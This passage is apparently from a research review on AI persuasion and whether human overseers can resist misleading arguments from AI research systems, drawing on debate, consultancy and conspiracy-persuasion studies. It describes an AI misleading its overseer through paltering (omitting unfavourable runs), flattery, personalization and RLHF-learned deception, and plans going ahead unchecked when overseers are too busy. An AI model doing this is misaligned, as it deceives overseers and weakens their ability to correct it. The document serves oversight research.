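The 1-point result depends on both how often the covert chatbot had a chance to argue and how well its arguments worked. Most people presumably ask a chatbot about recipes, emails and homework far more often than about economic policy. If the topic hardly ever came up, the experiment provides little evidence of what covert persuasion can do when the topic comes up every day. The open conversation may also have had an advantage because it came at the end, while the effect of a remark in the second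 week had more time to fade.

An AI research system reports daily on the experiments it would choose to continue, so every report is an opportunity for influence. It can call a weak result "promising" or leave an awkward graph for the appendix without arguing openly. The covert group in this experiment faced the same sort of influence, but probably much less often. The researcher's memo, by contrast, resembles the open conversation, which had the large effect.

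### Why campaigns see so little of this

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the persuasive effects found in studies have not appeared outside them. Campaigns in the 2026 American midterm elections spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of that, lost badly, and did worse than the polls had predicted. When one campaign used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% replied. None of the five foreign propaganda operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject gained a real audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an elaborate operation that included a fake think tank but also seems to have reached few people.

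Some of this evidence is weak. The large laboratory effects came from conversations, so advertisements made with AI are a poor test of them. The Republicans might also have lost by more without their AI-made advertisements. Propaganda that works may go unnoticed, and OpenAI can report only the operations it catches. During the four-month experiment on r/ChangeMyView, users never voiced a suspicion that the Zurich accounts were AI.

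The reply rate is more informative because it suggests a cause. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. An experiment with paid participants measures acceptance, since all of them receive the message. In a campaign, the average effect is roughly the share of people who receive the message multiplied by the effect on those who do. If the 1.7% who replied were moved by 12.9 points, as much as the participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the average across everyone the campaign texted would be 0.017 × 12.9, or about 0.2 points, which is too small for a poll to detect.

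Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, an AI campaign spends $48 to $75 for each voter it persuades, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving is much smaller than the near-zero cost of generating the text would suggest.

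The Zurich experiment supports this explanation. It took place on a public website with unpaid users, and the AI comments were still persuasive. The main difference from a campaign is that the forum's users come to read arguments against their own opinions. This suggests that laboratory effects can appear elsewhere when people attend to an argument, and that the effects are so small in campaigns because voters rarely do.

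### Attention when the reader is an overseer

An overseer's job includes reading the AI system's reports. If she reads all of them, the share of messages received is close to 1. Limited exposure reduces a 13-point effect to 0.2 points for a campaign, but the effect on her would remain about 13 points, to the extent that she accepts the arguments as readily as a member of the public. Any protection therefore has to come from how she evaluates the arguments after reading them.

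Tadepalli lists other features that make persuasion easy in studies. Participants have volunteered their attention and probably don't hold their views very strongly. The AI can write long, coherent paragraphs, and people trust it by default. Most of this also applies to the researcher, but she holds a firm view, and Simon agrees that an existing view is harder to shift.

Her attention is still limited, and if she has twenty memos to read she may skim or skip some. The effect depends on what happens when she does nothing. In the running case the experiments stay off until she restarts them, so an unread memo has no effect, just as a campaign's texts don't change the opinions of voters who ignore them. But if her laboratory lets the AI system carry out its plans unless someone objects within a day, its plans go ahead whenever she is too busy to read the memos, and she may lose control of the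 decision.

Among the people in these studies, forum posters are probably the most similar to expert technical overseers, because both have written down a position with reasons and expect objections to it.

But a poster risks very little by awarding a delta, and doing so makes the poster look open-minded. The comments in the Zurich archive deal with constitutional rights and school detention, but also with a fictional character's loyalty and the quality of Costco's chicken. The researcher has more at stake and knows her subject, while a poster may know no more about school discipline than most people do. Both differences suggest that she would change her mind less often than the posters did.

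Other differences point the opposite way. The AI comments had a median length of 226 words and came from strangers, unlike her memo. A poster also hears from other people, whereas nobody else responds to a private memo unless the researcher shows it to someone. In the discussion about teachers' pay, one AI-style objection was that paying physics teachers more would make English teachers resentful, and another user replied that a colleague who resented this would be the one at fault.

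## Questions with a right answer: when an AI argues for a false one

When a question has a known answer, researchers can count how often an AI talks people out of it, which they can't do with opinions on tax policy. This makes these studies more like research oversight, because the researcher's order to stop the experiments was also either right or wrong. In most of the studies, people gave way more often when the AI was right than when it was wrong, but they still gave up many right answers. The participants were again mostly members of the public, and the studies were set up so that some of them knew less than the AI.

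### A quiz with money at stake

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 people a ten-question quiz and rewarded them for right answers. The questions covered trivia, illusions and forecasts, and each had two possible answers. A fifth of the participants worked alone. The others chatted about each question with a partner, either another participant or Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without knowing which. The partner argued for either the right or the wrong answer, chosen at random, and human partners earned money when they persuaded the quiz taker. The quiz takers knew that their partner's input might not be helpful.

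People who worked alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answers and fell to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong ones. The paid human persuaders had smaller effects in both directions, raising accuracy to 78.0% and lowering it to 62.4%.

Claude seems to have lowered accuracy more when it argued for wrong answers (15.1 points) than it raised accuracy when it argued for right ones (12.2 points), but people who worked alone were right about 70% of the time, so there were more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to correct. Liu and colleagues compared quiz takers with that group, not with their own earlier answers, so the data allow only a rough estimate of how often Claude changed people's answers. It corrected about 41% of the answers they would otherwise have got wrong (12.2 out of 29.8) and spoiled about 22% of those they would have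 got right (15.1 out of 70.2). The participants therefore had some ability to tell when Claude was right, but an overseer with the same rates would give up about one in five of her right decisions when her AI system disputed them.

A follow-up study used DeepSeek v3 and replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. People were 8.3 points more accurate than those who worked alone when DeepSeek argued for right answers, and 17.5 points less accurate when it argued for wrong ones. DeepSeek was no more persuasive than the first study's paid human persuaders when arguing for right answers, but it was more persuasive when arguing for wrong ones, winning people over on 34.7% of those questions compared with 28.2% for the humans. Claude had been more persuasive than the humans in both cases.

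Part of Claude's advantage may have come from words such as "completely" and "definitely", which it used more often than people did. Liu and colleagues found this in an exploratory analysis, and such words may only accompany other features of Claude's writing. They would probably help a research memo less, since a researcher may well be suspicious of a "definitely" about three weeks of experiments.

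The models became less persuasive during the quiz, while the human persuaders did not. Claude's success rate began about 13 points above theirs and fell by about 1 point with each question. Most of the decline came from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. After staying at least 80% sure of a right answer while Claude argued against it, people went along with Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. People who know more would both notice Claude's wrong answers more often and follow it less, which could explain some of that gap. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because noticing a human persuader's wrong answer made no such difference.

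This looks like a natural defence, in which people trust the AI less after catching it in an error. However, the quiz gave them many chances to catch errors, because Claude argued for the wrong answer about half the time and some of those answers were easy to recognize as wrong. An AI system that helps run a laboratory is presumably right about most of what its overseer can check, and the errors she can't recognize wouldn't reduce her trust in it.

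### Conspiracy theories and an instruction to be accurate

Quiz takers may care little about the answers, but people have more of a view on conspiracy theories, the subject of *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then talked with a model that the researchers had told to argue for or against the theory, and rated their belief again. About nine in ten of the theories were false, according to the researchers' automated fact-check.

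| Model | Change in belief when it argued against the theory | Change when it argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 |
| Standard GPT-4o | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | −11.0 | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −17.1 | +23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3 | +16.1 |
| Grok 4 | −18.5 | +20.9 |

These changes were measured from before to after the conversation, without a control group, because similar earlier experiments had found almost no change in people who chatted about something else. On average, the models promoted the theories about as well as they refuted them. Large changes were more often towards the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. But people in that experiment also rated the arguments for the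 theory as stronger and said they had learned more from them, so how convincing an argument felt was a poor guide to whether it was right.

The shifts toward belief are not strictly false reversals, because few participants had a firm judgment to give up. They had chosen theories they were unsure about, and their average belief in the first experiment started at 55. The researcher in the running case does have a firm judgment, which may help her. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that true claims had an advantage only when people were already very confident in their own answer.

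The instruction to be accurate cut the effect of arguing for a theory by roughly two-thirds and left the effect of arguing against it about the same. Part of the reduction came from GPT-4o failing to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it should have, and often ending up arguing against it while setting out the facts. When it did promote the theory, its arguments had only 64% of the effect they had in standard GPT-4o. The share of its claims that were clearly false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%.

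Even so, the model moved people toward mostly false theories, largely with true statements. It could stress suggestive facts, leave out context or place two true claims side by side so that they implied a false one. Costello and colleagues call this "paltering", and it is a serious problem for an overseer who checks a memo claim by claim. Suppose the AI's memo describes six runs in which better test questions restored the effect, and omits four in which they did not. Every sentence about the six runs can be true and have a reference that supports it. To notice the missing runs, the overseer would need a list of all the runs from a source other than the memo.

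When the researchers told GPT-5.2, a newer model, to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations, and belief in it fell by 14.0 points. This shows that developers can build a model that resists instructions to spread known falsehoods. The result is less reassuring about research, where an AI can mislead without being told to. If it has misread its own results, it can follow an instruction to be accurate and still argue for the wrong conclusion.

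After the first experiment, another conversation rebutted the false claims, and belief in the theory fell to about 6 points below where it had started. The researchers could rebut the claims because they knew which ones were false, which nobody knows yet in the running case.

### One adviser or two

Researchers who study "scalable oversight", the supervision of AI systems by people or models that know less than they do, test false arguments more directly, using two main formats. In a consultancy, one AI argues for an assigned answer, and a judge questions it and then decides. The assigned answer is wrong half the time, and the judge doesn't know when. In a debate, two equally capable AIs argue for opposite answers, and each can point out the other's mistakes. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, and their proposal depends on the idea that telling a lie is harder than refuting one.

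Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested both formats, debate and consultancy, with questions about science-fiction stories. The arguers had read the story and could show the judge short quotations that the software marked as genuine. The judges had not read it, and nearly all began with close to 50% confidence in each answer. When the arguers were people, most of them from a university debating team, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. When a human consultant argued for the wrong answer, the judge accepted it 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

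GPT-4 gave a different result because it was bad at arguing for wrong answers. Judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies. They were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 defended the wrong answer, but only 74% when it defended the right one. A later version, GPT-4-Turbo, no longer had this weakness. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used it with the same kind of stories, and human judges were right 60% of the time without help, 78% after a consultancy and 88% after a debate.

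Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were, by generating several arguments and using the one that another model rated most convincing. AI judges made more correct decisions when debaters were more persuasive, but fewer when consultants were. Selecting arguments this way helped a consultant more when it was defending the wrong answer, probably because models were already good at arguing for right ones. In a debate, the opponent could use the same method.

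### Judges who already have an opinion

The science-fiction judges knew nothing about the story beforehand, so they had no view to defend. Two later projects used subjects on which judges already had beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people with either mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19 to judge specific claims about the disease. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the arguer. In both projects, judges also answered before hearing the arguments. The table gives the accuracy of human judges, with their earlier accuracy in brackets where the researchers measured it.

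| Study | Who argued | After a consultancy | After a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | people | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 60.0% (61.4%) | 70.1% (63.2%) |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 48.8% (51.3%) | 57.6% (41.3%) |

Debate kept its advantage, though the newest evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Carro and colleagues' debate group started at 41.3% accuracy, worse than guessing, so some of its improvement may have been regression to the mean. With only about a hundred people in each format, the final gap of 9 points could also be due to chance. The change in the consultancy results matters more for an overseer. In the story experiments, judges did better with a consultant who might be lying than with no help, but in the newer experiments,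 judges who already had an opinion did no better after a consultancy than before it.

Rahman and colleagues' data also show how often judges changed their answer when the consultant disagreed with them. In 83 consultancies, the judge was wrong at first and the consultant argued for the right answer. The judge switched in 74.7% of these (relative AI reliance). In another 140, the judge was right at first and the consultant argued for the wrong answer. The judge kept the right answer in only 49.3% of these (relative self-reliance). Rahman and colleagues write that a consultant's disagreement often triggered resistance, but across both groups judges changed their answer in about 60% of cases.

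Confidence protected judges to some extent. Among judges who started with the right answer, 26.7% of those at least 70% confident in it had a wrong answer after a consultancy, compared with 40.7% of those less than 40% confident. These rates are lower than the one above because they include consultants who agreed with the judge. After debates, where judges heard both sides, the rates were 13.1% for the confident judges and 11.8% for the unsure ones, both lower than the rate for confident judges who heard only one side.

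### An AI that is usually right

A consultant that is wrong half the time is useful in an experiment but unrealistic. A real AI system chooses its own position, an arrangement called "open consultancy", and is probably right more often than not. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied this situation by telling participants, truthfully, that the model was usually but not always right. In the first of two experiments, GPT-4 could answer 75% of the questions correctly. Reading its arguments for both possible answers helped people when GPT-4's own answer was wrong, but did not improve their accuracy overall.

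In the second experiment, people researched GPT-4's answers online, some with its guidance on what to look up. Both groups became more confident in its answers, even the wrong ones. So looking things up did not reliably protect people without specialist knowledge from trusting wrong answers. An expert would probably search better, but she could also become more confident in a wrong answer if she starts from the memo's references and looks for evidence that supports it.

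The share of an overseer's reversals that are mistakes depends heavily on how often the AI is right. Suppose she receives 100 AI memos disputing her decisions and switches as often as Rahman and colleagues' judges did. If the AI is right in 50 of them, she makes about 37 correct reversals and 25 mistaken ones, so 40% of her reversals are mistakes. If the AI is right in 90, she makes about 67 correct reversals and 5 mistaken ones, so only 7% are mistakes.

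In the second case, her judgment makes the results worse. She decides correctly about 72 times out of 100, but would be right 90 times if she always followed the AI's recommendation. A laboratory that counted only right decisions would therefore have her always follow the AI. But then all ten of the AI's errors would go through, including any that are far more serious than the rest. Her job is to catch those errors, and at these rates she would catch about half.

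Training may also make an AI's errors harder to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with automatic stand-ins for human approval. Evaluators accepted the models' wrong answers more often after this training, by 24.1 percentage points on reading questions and 18.3 on programming tasks. The programming evaluators were ten students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests.

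A later examination of the code casts doubt on how general this result is. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* reports that on the reading task the software cut most stories so short that the model could not have worked out the answer, so it could learn little except how to sound right. When the critics fixed this in one of the three training setups and used a newer model, training made answers more accurate, but they did not repeat the tests with human evaluators. On the programming task, the cuts affected only about a third of the problems. The finding about programmers is therefore uncertain, but it is still unusual evidence about people who had relevant skills and could test the AI's output.

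### How far an overseer resembles these judges

The judges in the story experiments were deliberately kept from reading the story, so they could recognize a false account of it only from the arguers' words and quotations. The researcher in the running case knows the field and has seen the results herself, so the rates at which judges accepted false answers probably overstate her risk at this stage.

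An expert's advantage depends on knowing things the AI doesn't. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had done better than either alone, a result that seemed promising for oversight. They concluded that people had probably answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. This works well only while people's knowledge fills gaps in the model's, so it becomes less useful as models improve. It also doesn't help people judge an argument on a question they can't answer themselves.

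The overseer's lead over the AI can also shrink even if her expertise stays the same. Suppose the system completes 200 runs in a month and she reads its reports on 20 of them. She still knows more than most people about detecting dishonest answers, but whether badly chosen test questions caused this decline depends on details of the runs. On that question, she is moving toward the position of a judge who sees only the quotations an arguer selects. In Michael and colleagues' human consultancies, judges saw an average of 5.8% of the story.

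A larger gap probably means worse oversight. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that Engels and colleagues compared four kinds of oversight game, including debate, and that the overseer succeeded less often in all of them as the supervised system became stronger. Unlike the judges, the researcher can narrow the gap by reading the logs. Khan and colleagues use a comparison figure of about 89% accuracy on the hard questions for people who can read the whole story. But access to the logs helps the researcher only to the extent that she reads them, and the gap will widen again if the system produces results faster than she can read them.

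The memo also puts her in a consultancy, the less favourable of the two formats, in which one AI system presents one side, she can question it, and then she decides. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a person's questioning of a single AI as having this structure. In a debate, a separate judge hears two sides that have the same information and the same ability to argue. The researcher has already given her reasons for stopping the experiments, but that doesn't make the running case a debate, because she is both the judge and the opposing side, and she has a day to answer a system that has information about every run.

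Asking the AI more questions may not make up for this. In Khan and colleagues' debates, judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate than those who only read a transcript. The judges didn't know the stories, so they may not have known what to ask. The researcher would ask better questions, such as which runs the memo leaves out, but she would still depend on the AI's answers unless she compared them with the logs.

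She could instead turn the consultancy into a debate by having another AI system argue for keeping the experiments off. That system would need the full logs, because it could not learn about the four missing runs from the memo alone. It would also need to be good at the subject. Carro and colleagues cite research with AI judges in which debate helped a judge who could see all the text only if the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. If both systems were copies of one model, they might also share the mistake that led to the memo, and the opponent would then argue its side badly or miss the decisive flaw.

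Colleagues could also help, if they judge separately. When Carro and colleagues combined the votes of several people who had each read a debate, group accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Letting people discuss their answers after reading the debate added nothing. This suggests that the researcher could give the memo and the opposing case to a few colleagues and collect their verdicts before any discussion.

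## Whether knowing the subject makes people harder to persuade

Most people in the oversight experiments began with little knowledge of the question they had to judge, whereas an expert overseer begins with a great deal. That knowledge may protect her from a bad argument, but psychologists disagree about its effects, and one account holds that it protects wrong beliefs as well as right ones. Experiments comparing more and less knowledgeable people found at most a modest benefit from knowledge, and none recruited professionals in the field.

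### Two accounts of what knowledge does

The elaboration likelihood model is a theory of persuasion that the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s. "Elaboration" means thinking about the arguments in a message. People who are able and willing to do this respond to the quality of the arguments, so good arguments change their minds and bad ones fail or even backfire. People who can't or don't want to do it rely on surface cues, such as the number of arguments or the source's apparent expertise. Most people usually fall somewhere in between.

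In a 1981 experiment by Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman, students heard a proposal that their university should require a final examination for graduation. Those who thought the examination would begin the next year responded mainly to the strength of the arguments, while those who thought it was ten years away responded mainly to whether the proposal came from an expert source.

People who know a subject are better able to think through arguments about it. The theory predicts that an attentive expert will reject weak arguments that would sway a layperson, but will respond to strong ones more than a layperson would. Knowledge should have little effect on how experts respond when they are too busy to use it.

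A "strong" argument in this theory need not be correct. Petty and Cacioppo sorted arguments by testing whether they prompted mostly favourable thoughts in people. An argument with a well-hidden flaw could pass that test even with expert readers, and it would then be more likely to mislead a researcher who thought hard about it than one who ignored it.

The rival account is that people who know a subject well can find an objection to almost any argument, and that they look hardest for objections to conclusions they dislike. Charles Taber and Milton Lodge reported this pattern in 2006 among students reading arguments about gun control and affirmative action. The students attacked arguments against their own view and accepted those in favour of it, and those who knew most about politics showed the strongest bias.

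The two accounts make similar predictions when the overseer is right and the AI argues badly, but they differ when she is wrong. If knowledge mainly helps her evaluate arguments, it should raise both relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance, at least where correct arguments look better to an expert than incorrect ones. If knowledge mainly supplies objections, it should raise relative self-reliance but lower relative AI reliance, so a mistaken expert should be harder to correct than a mistaken layperson.

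### One argument and two readers

Bayes' rule gives a standard for how much an argument should change a reader's belief in a claim. The reader multiplies the prior odds that the claim is true by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of meeting an argument this convincing if the claim is true, divided by the probability of meeting one if it is false.

Take the memo's claim that badly chosen test questions caused the decline. Suppose the researcher, who has studied the results, gives the claim a 10% chance of being true, while a layperson with no opinion gives it 50%. Both find the memo equally convincing, and both allow for two kinds of source. A reliable AI would produce a case this convincing for 90% of true claims but only 10% of false ones. A one-sided AI would produce one for 90% of claims, true or false. If a reader's trust *t* is the probability that the AI is reliable, the likelihood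 ratio is:

0.9 ÷ (0.1*t* + 0.9(1 − *t*))

With 90% trust, the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.18, or 5. The researcher's odds rise from 1:9 to 5:9 (a probability of 36%), and the layperson's from 1:1 to 5:1 (83%).

| Trust in the AI | Likelihood ratio | Layperson, starting at 50% | Researcher, starting at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 90% | 50% |
| 90% | 5 | 83% | 36% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 64% | 17% |
| 0% | 1 | 50% | 10% |

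In the row for 90% trust, the layperson moves 33 points and the researcher 26. Both follow the same rule, and the researcher moves less only because she starts with a firmer view. Knowledgeable people who move less than others in an experiment may likewise have firmer views without being better judges of the argument.

Trust can outweigh this difference. A researcher with 90% trust moves 26 points, while a layperson with 50% trust moves 14. After a year of good advice from the same AI system, an overseer may well trust it more than a member of the public trusts an unfamiliar chatbot.

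Expertise may also change the likelihood ratio. Suppose the researcher's knowledge lets her see through half of the false cases that would convince a layperson. This doubles the likelihood ratio of an argument that still convinces her, to 10 at 90% trust, and she ends at 53%. She now has reason to reverse her decision, while the less discerning reader in the table with the same starting view did not. The example illustrates the elaboration likelihood model's prediction that good judges of arguments should sometimes shift their views more.

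The argument should also affect her trust in the AI. If she starts with 90% trust and the AI argues for a claim she thinks is probably false, her trust should fall to 64%. The layperson's should fall only to 83%, because he had no reason to doubt the claim. People who know a subject therefore have a way to detect an unreliable source even if nobody tells them the right answers.

### Learning that an adviser is wrong

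Jones and colleagues tested whether people learn this way, using 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. One question was which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that speeds up. The correct answer is forward. The researchers chose questions that people often get wrong, and participants answered about half correctly. Participants first answered all 30 questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and answered those five again.

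The adviser was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments, and the researchers told it which answer to defend. Depending on the participant's group, it was always right, right half the time, or always wrong in the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often participants switched to its answer in that conversation.

| Experiment | Participants learned the right answers as they went | Average confidence before the last conversation | Adviser always right so far | Adviser right half the time so far | Adviser always wrong so far |
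|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 21 | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | no | 23 | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, with feedback | yes | 95 | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3, without feedback | no | 95 | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4, with GPT-5 | yes | 90 | 90% | 55% | not tested |

People who received ground-truth feedback followed an adviser less if it had been wrong. Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong all four times was about as persuasive as one that had been right every time. The difference between 38% and 48% in the third experiment is small enough to be due to chance.

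The third experiment is the most relevant to the researcher. Each participant's last question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the AI always argued for a wrong answer, so every switch was a false reversal. More than a third of the people without feedback gave up their answer. The researcher would have far more evidence for her position than a student has for an answer about a balloon, but she too may be without feedback, possibly for months.

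People without feedback could partly tell when the adviser was wrong. In the first conversation of the first two experiments, before the adviser had any record, they switched 84% of the time when it disagreed and was right, compared with 57% when it disagreed and was wrong. By the Bayesian standard, each false claim they rejected should have lowered their trust in the adviser. But in the last conversation they followed it no less than other people followed an adviser that had been right. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants felt sure enough to keep an answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

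An expert might conclude sooner that a system is unreliable, because she can often find out for herself that a claim is false. But she would have to treat the error as evidence about the system, not just correct it. If she fixes a wrong reference in Monday's report, she should read Tuesday's memo with more suspicion.

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with other participants acting as advisers. In first conversations where the adviser disagreed, people switched 83% of the time for GPT-5 and 50% of the time for a human. In the last conversation, GPT-5 was more persuasive after a good record than after a mixed one, but the record made no clear difference for humans (51% after a good record, 45% after a mixed one). Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI mostly starts high and falls when people see errors. If overseers' trust also starts high, it would stay high through a long run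 of advice that nobody can score.

Even with feedback, people's opinion of the adviser did not fully determine whether they followed it. In the first experiment, they rated the adviser that was always wrong 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but 61% had followed it in the last conversation. The rating came after that conversation, so some people may have formed their low opinion only then. They had also been close to guessing on the last question. But the feedback had already shown them that the adviser was wrong four times, which was a reason to choose the other answer.

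They could not tell why the adviser was wrong, either. They rated an honest mistake and an instruction to mislead as almost equally likely explanations (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7), although the researchers had told the adviser to mislead them. An overseer who catches repeated errors may face the same uncertainty, and a careless system calls for a different response than a deceptive one.

### Being confident and being right

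Across the four experiments, people were harder to persuade when they were more confident, but mainly if they were right. Jones and colleagues estimated that among people whose first answer was right, 82% of those who were 50% confident would switch when the AI disagreed, compared with 60% of those who were 90% confident. Among people whose first answer was wrong, the figures were 83% and 77%.

This is evidence against the simplest form of the counterargument account. If confidence only made people defend whatever they believed, it would have protected wrong answers as much as right ones. People who were confident and right probably knew more about why their answer was right, so they could use that knowledge to test the AI's argument.

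The benefit seems to depend on hearing an argument. In the third experiment, some participants saw only a one-line hint with the AI's answer. Without feedback, they were no more likely to accept a right hint than a wrong one, while people who talked with the AI about the same kinds of question switched 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Conversations were much more persuasive than hints overall, but the AI's arguments also gave people a chance to notice when it was wrong.

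However, confidence was a poor sign of being right, since 45% of the answers people held with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Suppose the AI disputes 100 such answers, 55 of them right and 45 wrong. At the switching rates above, people would give up about 33 right answers and correct about 35 wrong ones, leaving them with 57 right answers instead of 55. This calculation is rough because the rates come from selected conversations, but it shows how little confidence helped once wrong beliefs were almost as common as right ones.

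The 45% figure probably overstates the problem for an expert, since Jones and colleagues picked questions that mislead people. A physicist would know the answer to the balloon question. But the researcher isn't working on textbook questions, and a decision about an unexplained result could mislead a specialist as the balloon question misleads a student.

A person who exposes a contradiction can sometimes make the AI concede. In one question, a sourdough starter doubles in size each day and fills its jar on day 10. The jar is half full on day 9, but the AI had to argue for day 5, and it conceded in 54% of those conversations. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, though the researchers had by then dropped the questions that caused the most concessions. An expert who wins an argument on its merits should therefore not expect a newer model to admit it.

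### Subject knowledge and willingness to think

Participants also rated their own expertise in physics, logic and probability. People with higher ratings were more confident and more accurate on the initial questions, but they were not measurably harder to persuade (pooled p = .40). In probability, they were slightly easier to persuade.

This does not show that expertise has no effect. Only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", and 19% were "none". The test also measured overall resistance. If knowledge made people accept more right arguments and fewer wrong ones, the two changes could cancel out and hide the improvement in discernment.

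Willingness to think hard, which psychologists call "need for cognition", was a better predictor of resistance to persuasion. Jones and colleagues measured it in the first three experiments with statements about, for example, preferring tasks that require little thought. Participants one standard deviation higher in need for cognition were about 4 percentage points less likely to switch. This effect is small, and it fell just short of significance after a correction for testing ten traits (p = .054). The effect on changes in confidence remained clear after the correction.

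In the elaboration likelihood model, both ability and motivation matter, so the explanation for this result would be that people differed more in how much they wanted to think than in how much physics they knew. Another prediction of the model had less support. Jones and colleagues expected an adviser with a bad record to make people think harder and so get better at telling its true claims from its false ones, but this did not happen in the first experiment. People felt least sure about the last questions in that experiment, so they may have known too little for harder thinking to help. An overseer would know more, but the result is a reason to doubt that suspicion alone improves judgment.

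Flattery was one surface cue associated with successful persuasion. When the AI complimented a participant's reasoning in its first message, the odds that the participant would end up agreeing were about 2.5 times as high. Flattery wasn't randomly assigned, so it may not have caused the agreement. Appeals to experts and institutions were associated with failure when the researchers analyzed them on their own, which doesn't fit a simple picture of people deferring to authority.

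### Other comparisons of people who know more and less

In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI was more persuasive than humans by 7.0 points among people who knew less about a policy and by 5.4 points among people who knew more. The difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance. Of the 14 characteristics the researchers tested, only issue knowledge and the person's starting attitude clearly changed the AI's lead.

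These figures measure AI's lead over humans, not its total effect. Suppose AI moves less knowledgeable people by 14 points and humans move them by 7. Among more knowledgeable people, a lead of 5.4 could mean that AI moves them by 11 and humans by 5.6, so knowledge reduced both effects. It could also mean that AI still moves them by 14 and humans by 8.6, so knowledge gave no protection against AI. Still, the narrower lead fits the idea that claims persuade people less when they already know them.

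*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) provides more direct evidence from a study of 240 Americans who had invested in stocks. Participants ranked three real but anonymized drug companies as long-term investments, discussed them with GPT-5.4, and ranked them again. The researchers assigned the AI one of the six possible rankings in advance and had it argue for that ranking throughout.

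| | 152 beginner or intermediate investors | 88 advanced or expert investors |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 52.0% | 38.6% |
| Average move toward the AI's ranking (maximum 4) | 1.40 | 0.96 |
| Increase in confidence (0–100 scale) | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| How much they felt the AI had influenced them (1–7) | 5.14 | 4.29 |

Investors who rated themselves as more experienced moved less on every measure of their decisions, but none of those differences remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. The differences in how influenced they felt and in their confidence did remain significant. The pattern suggests that experience offers some protection, but nearly two in five of the more experienced investors still changed their ranking after a conversation of at most ten minutes.

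This experiment can't show whether the more experienced investors were better judges, because the researchers chose companies for which no ranking was clearly correct. These investors may simply have held firmer views, like the researcher in the Bayesian example. They also rated the AI as more ethical and sincere than the less experienced investors did, so distrust does not explain why the AI persuaded them less.

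The experiment was designed mainly to test personalization, which had a large effect. When the AI connected its case to the participant's job, age, income or values, 59% changed their ranking, compared with 35% when it did not. Matching the AI's style to the participant's personality had no clear effect. In the political experiments, personalization had added less than a point. This may be because a voter's income is a weak reason to change their view of a policy, while an investor can sensibly consider income and age when choosing between equally good options. Similarly, when two lines of research look equally promising, an AI could steer an overseer by stressing whatever she is known to care about.

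Personalization did not measurably change how participants rated the AI's advice, intelligence or trustworthiness, and the researchers found no sign that it worked less well on experienced investors. People who started further from the AI's ranking judged its advice less correct but still moved further toward it, partly because they had more room to move. The unreliable adviser in Jones and colleagues' experiment likewise influenced people who doubted its advice.

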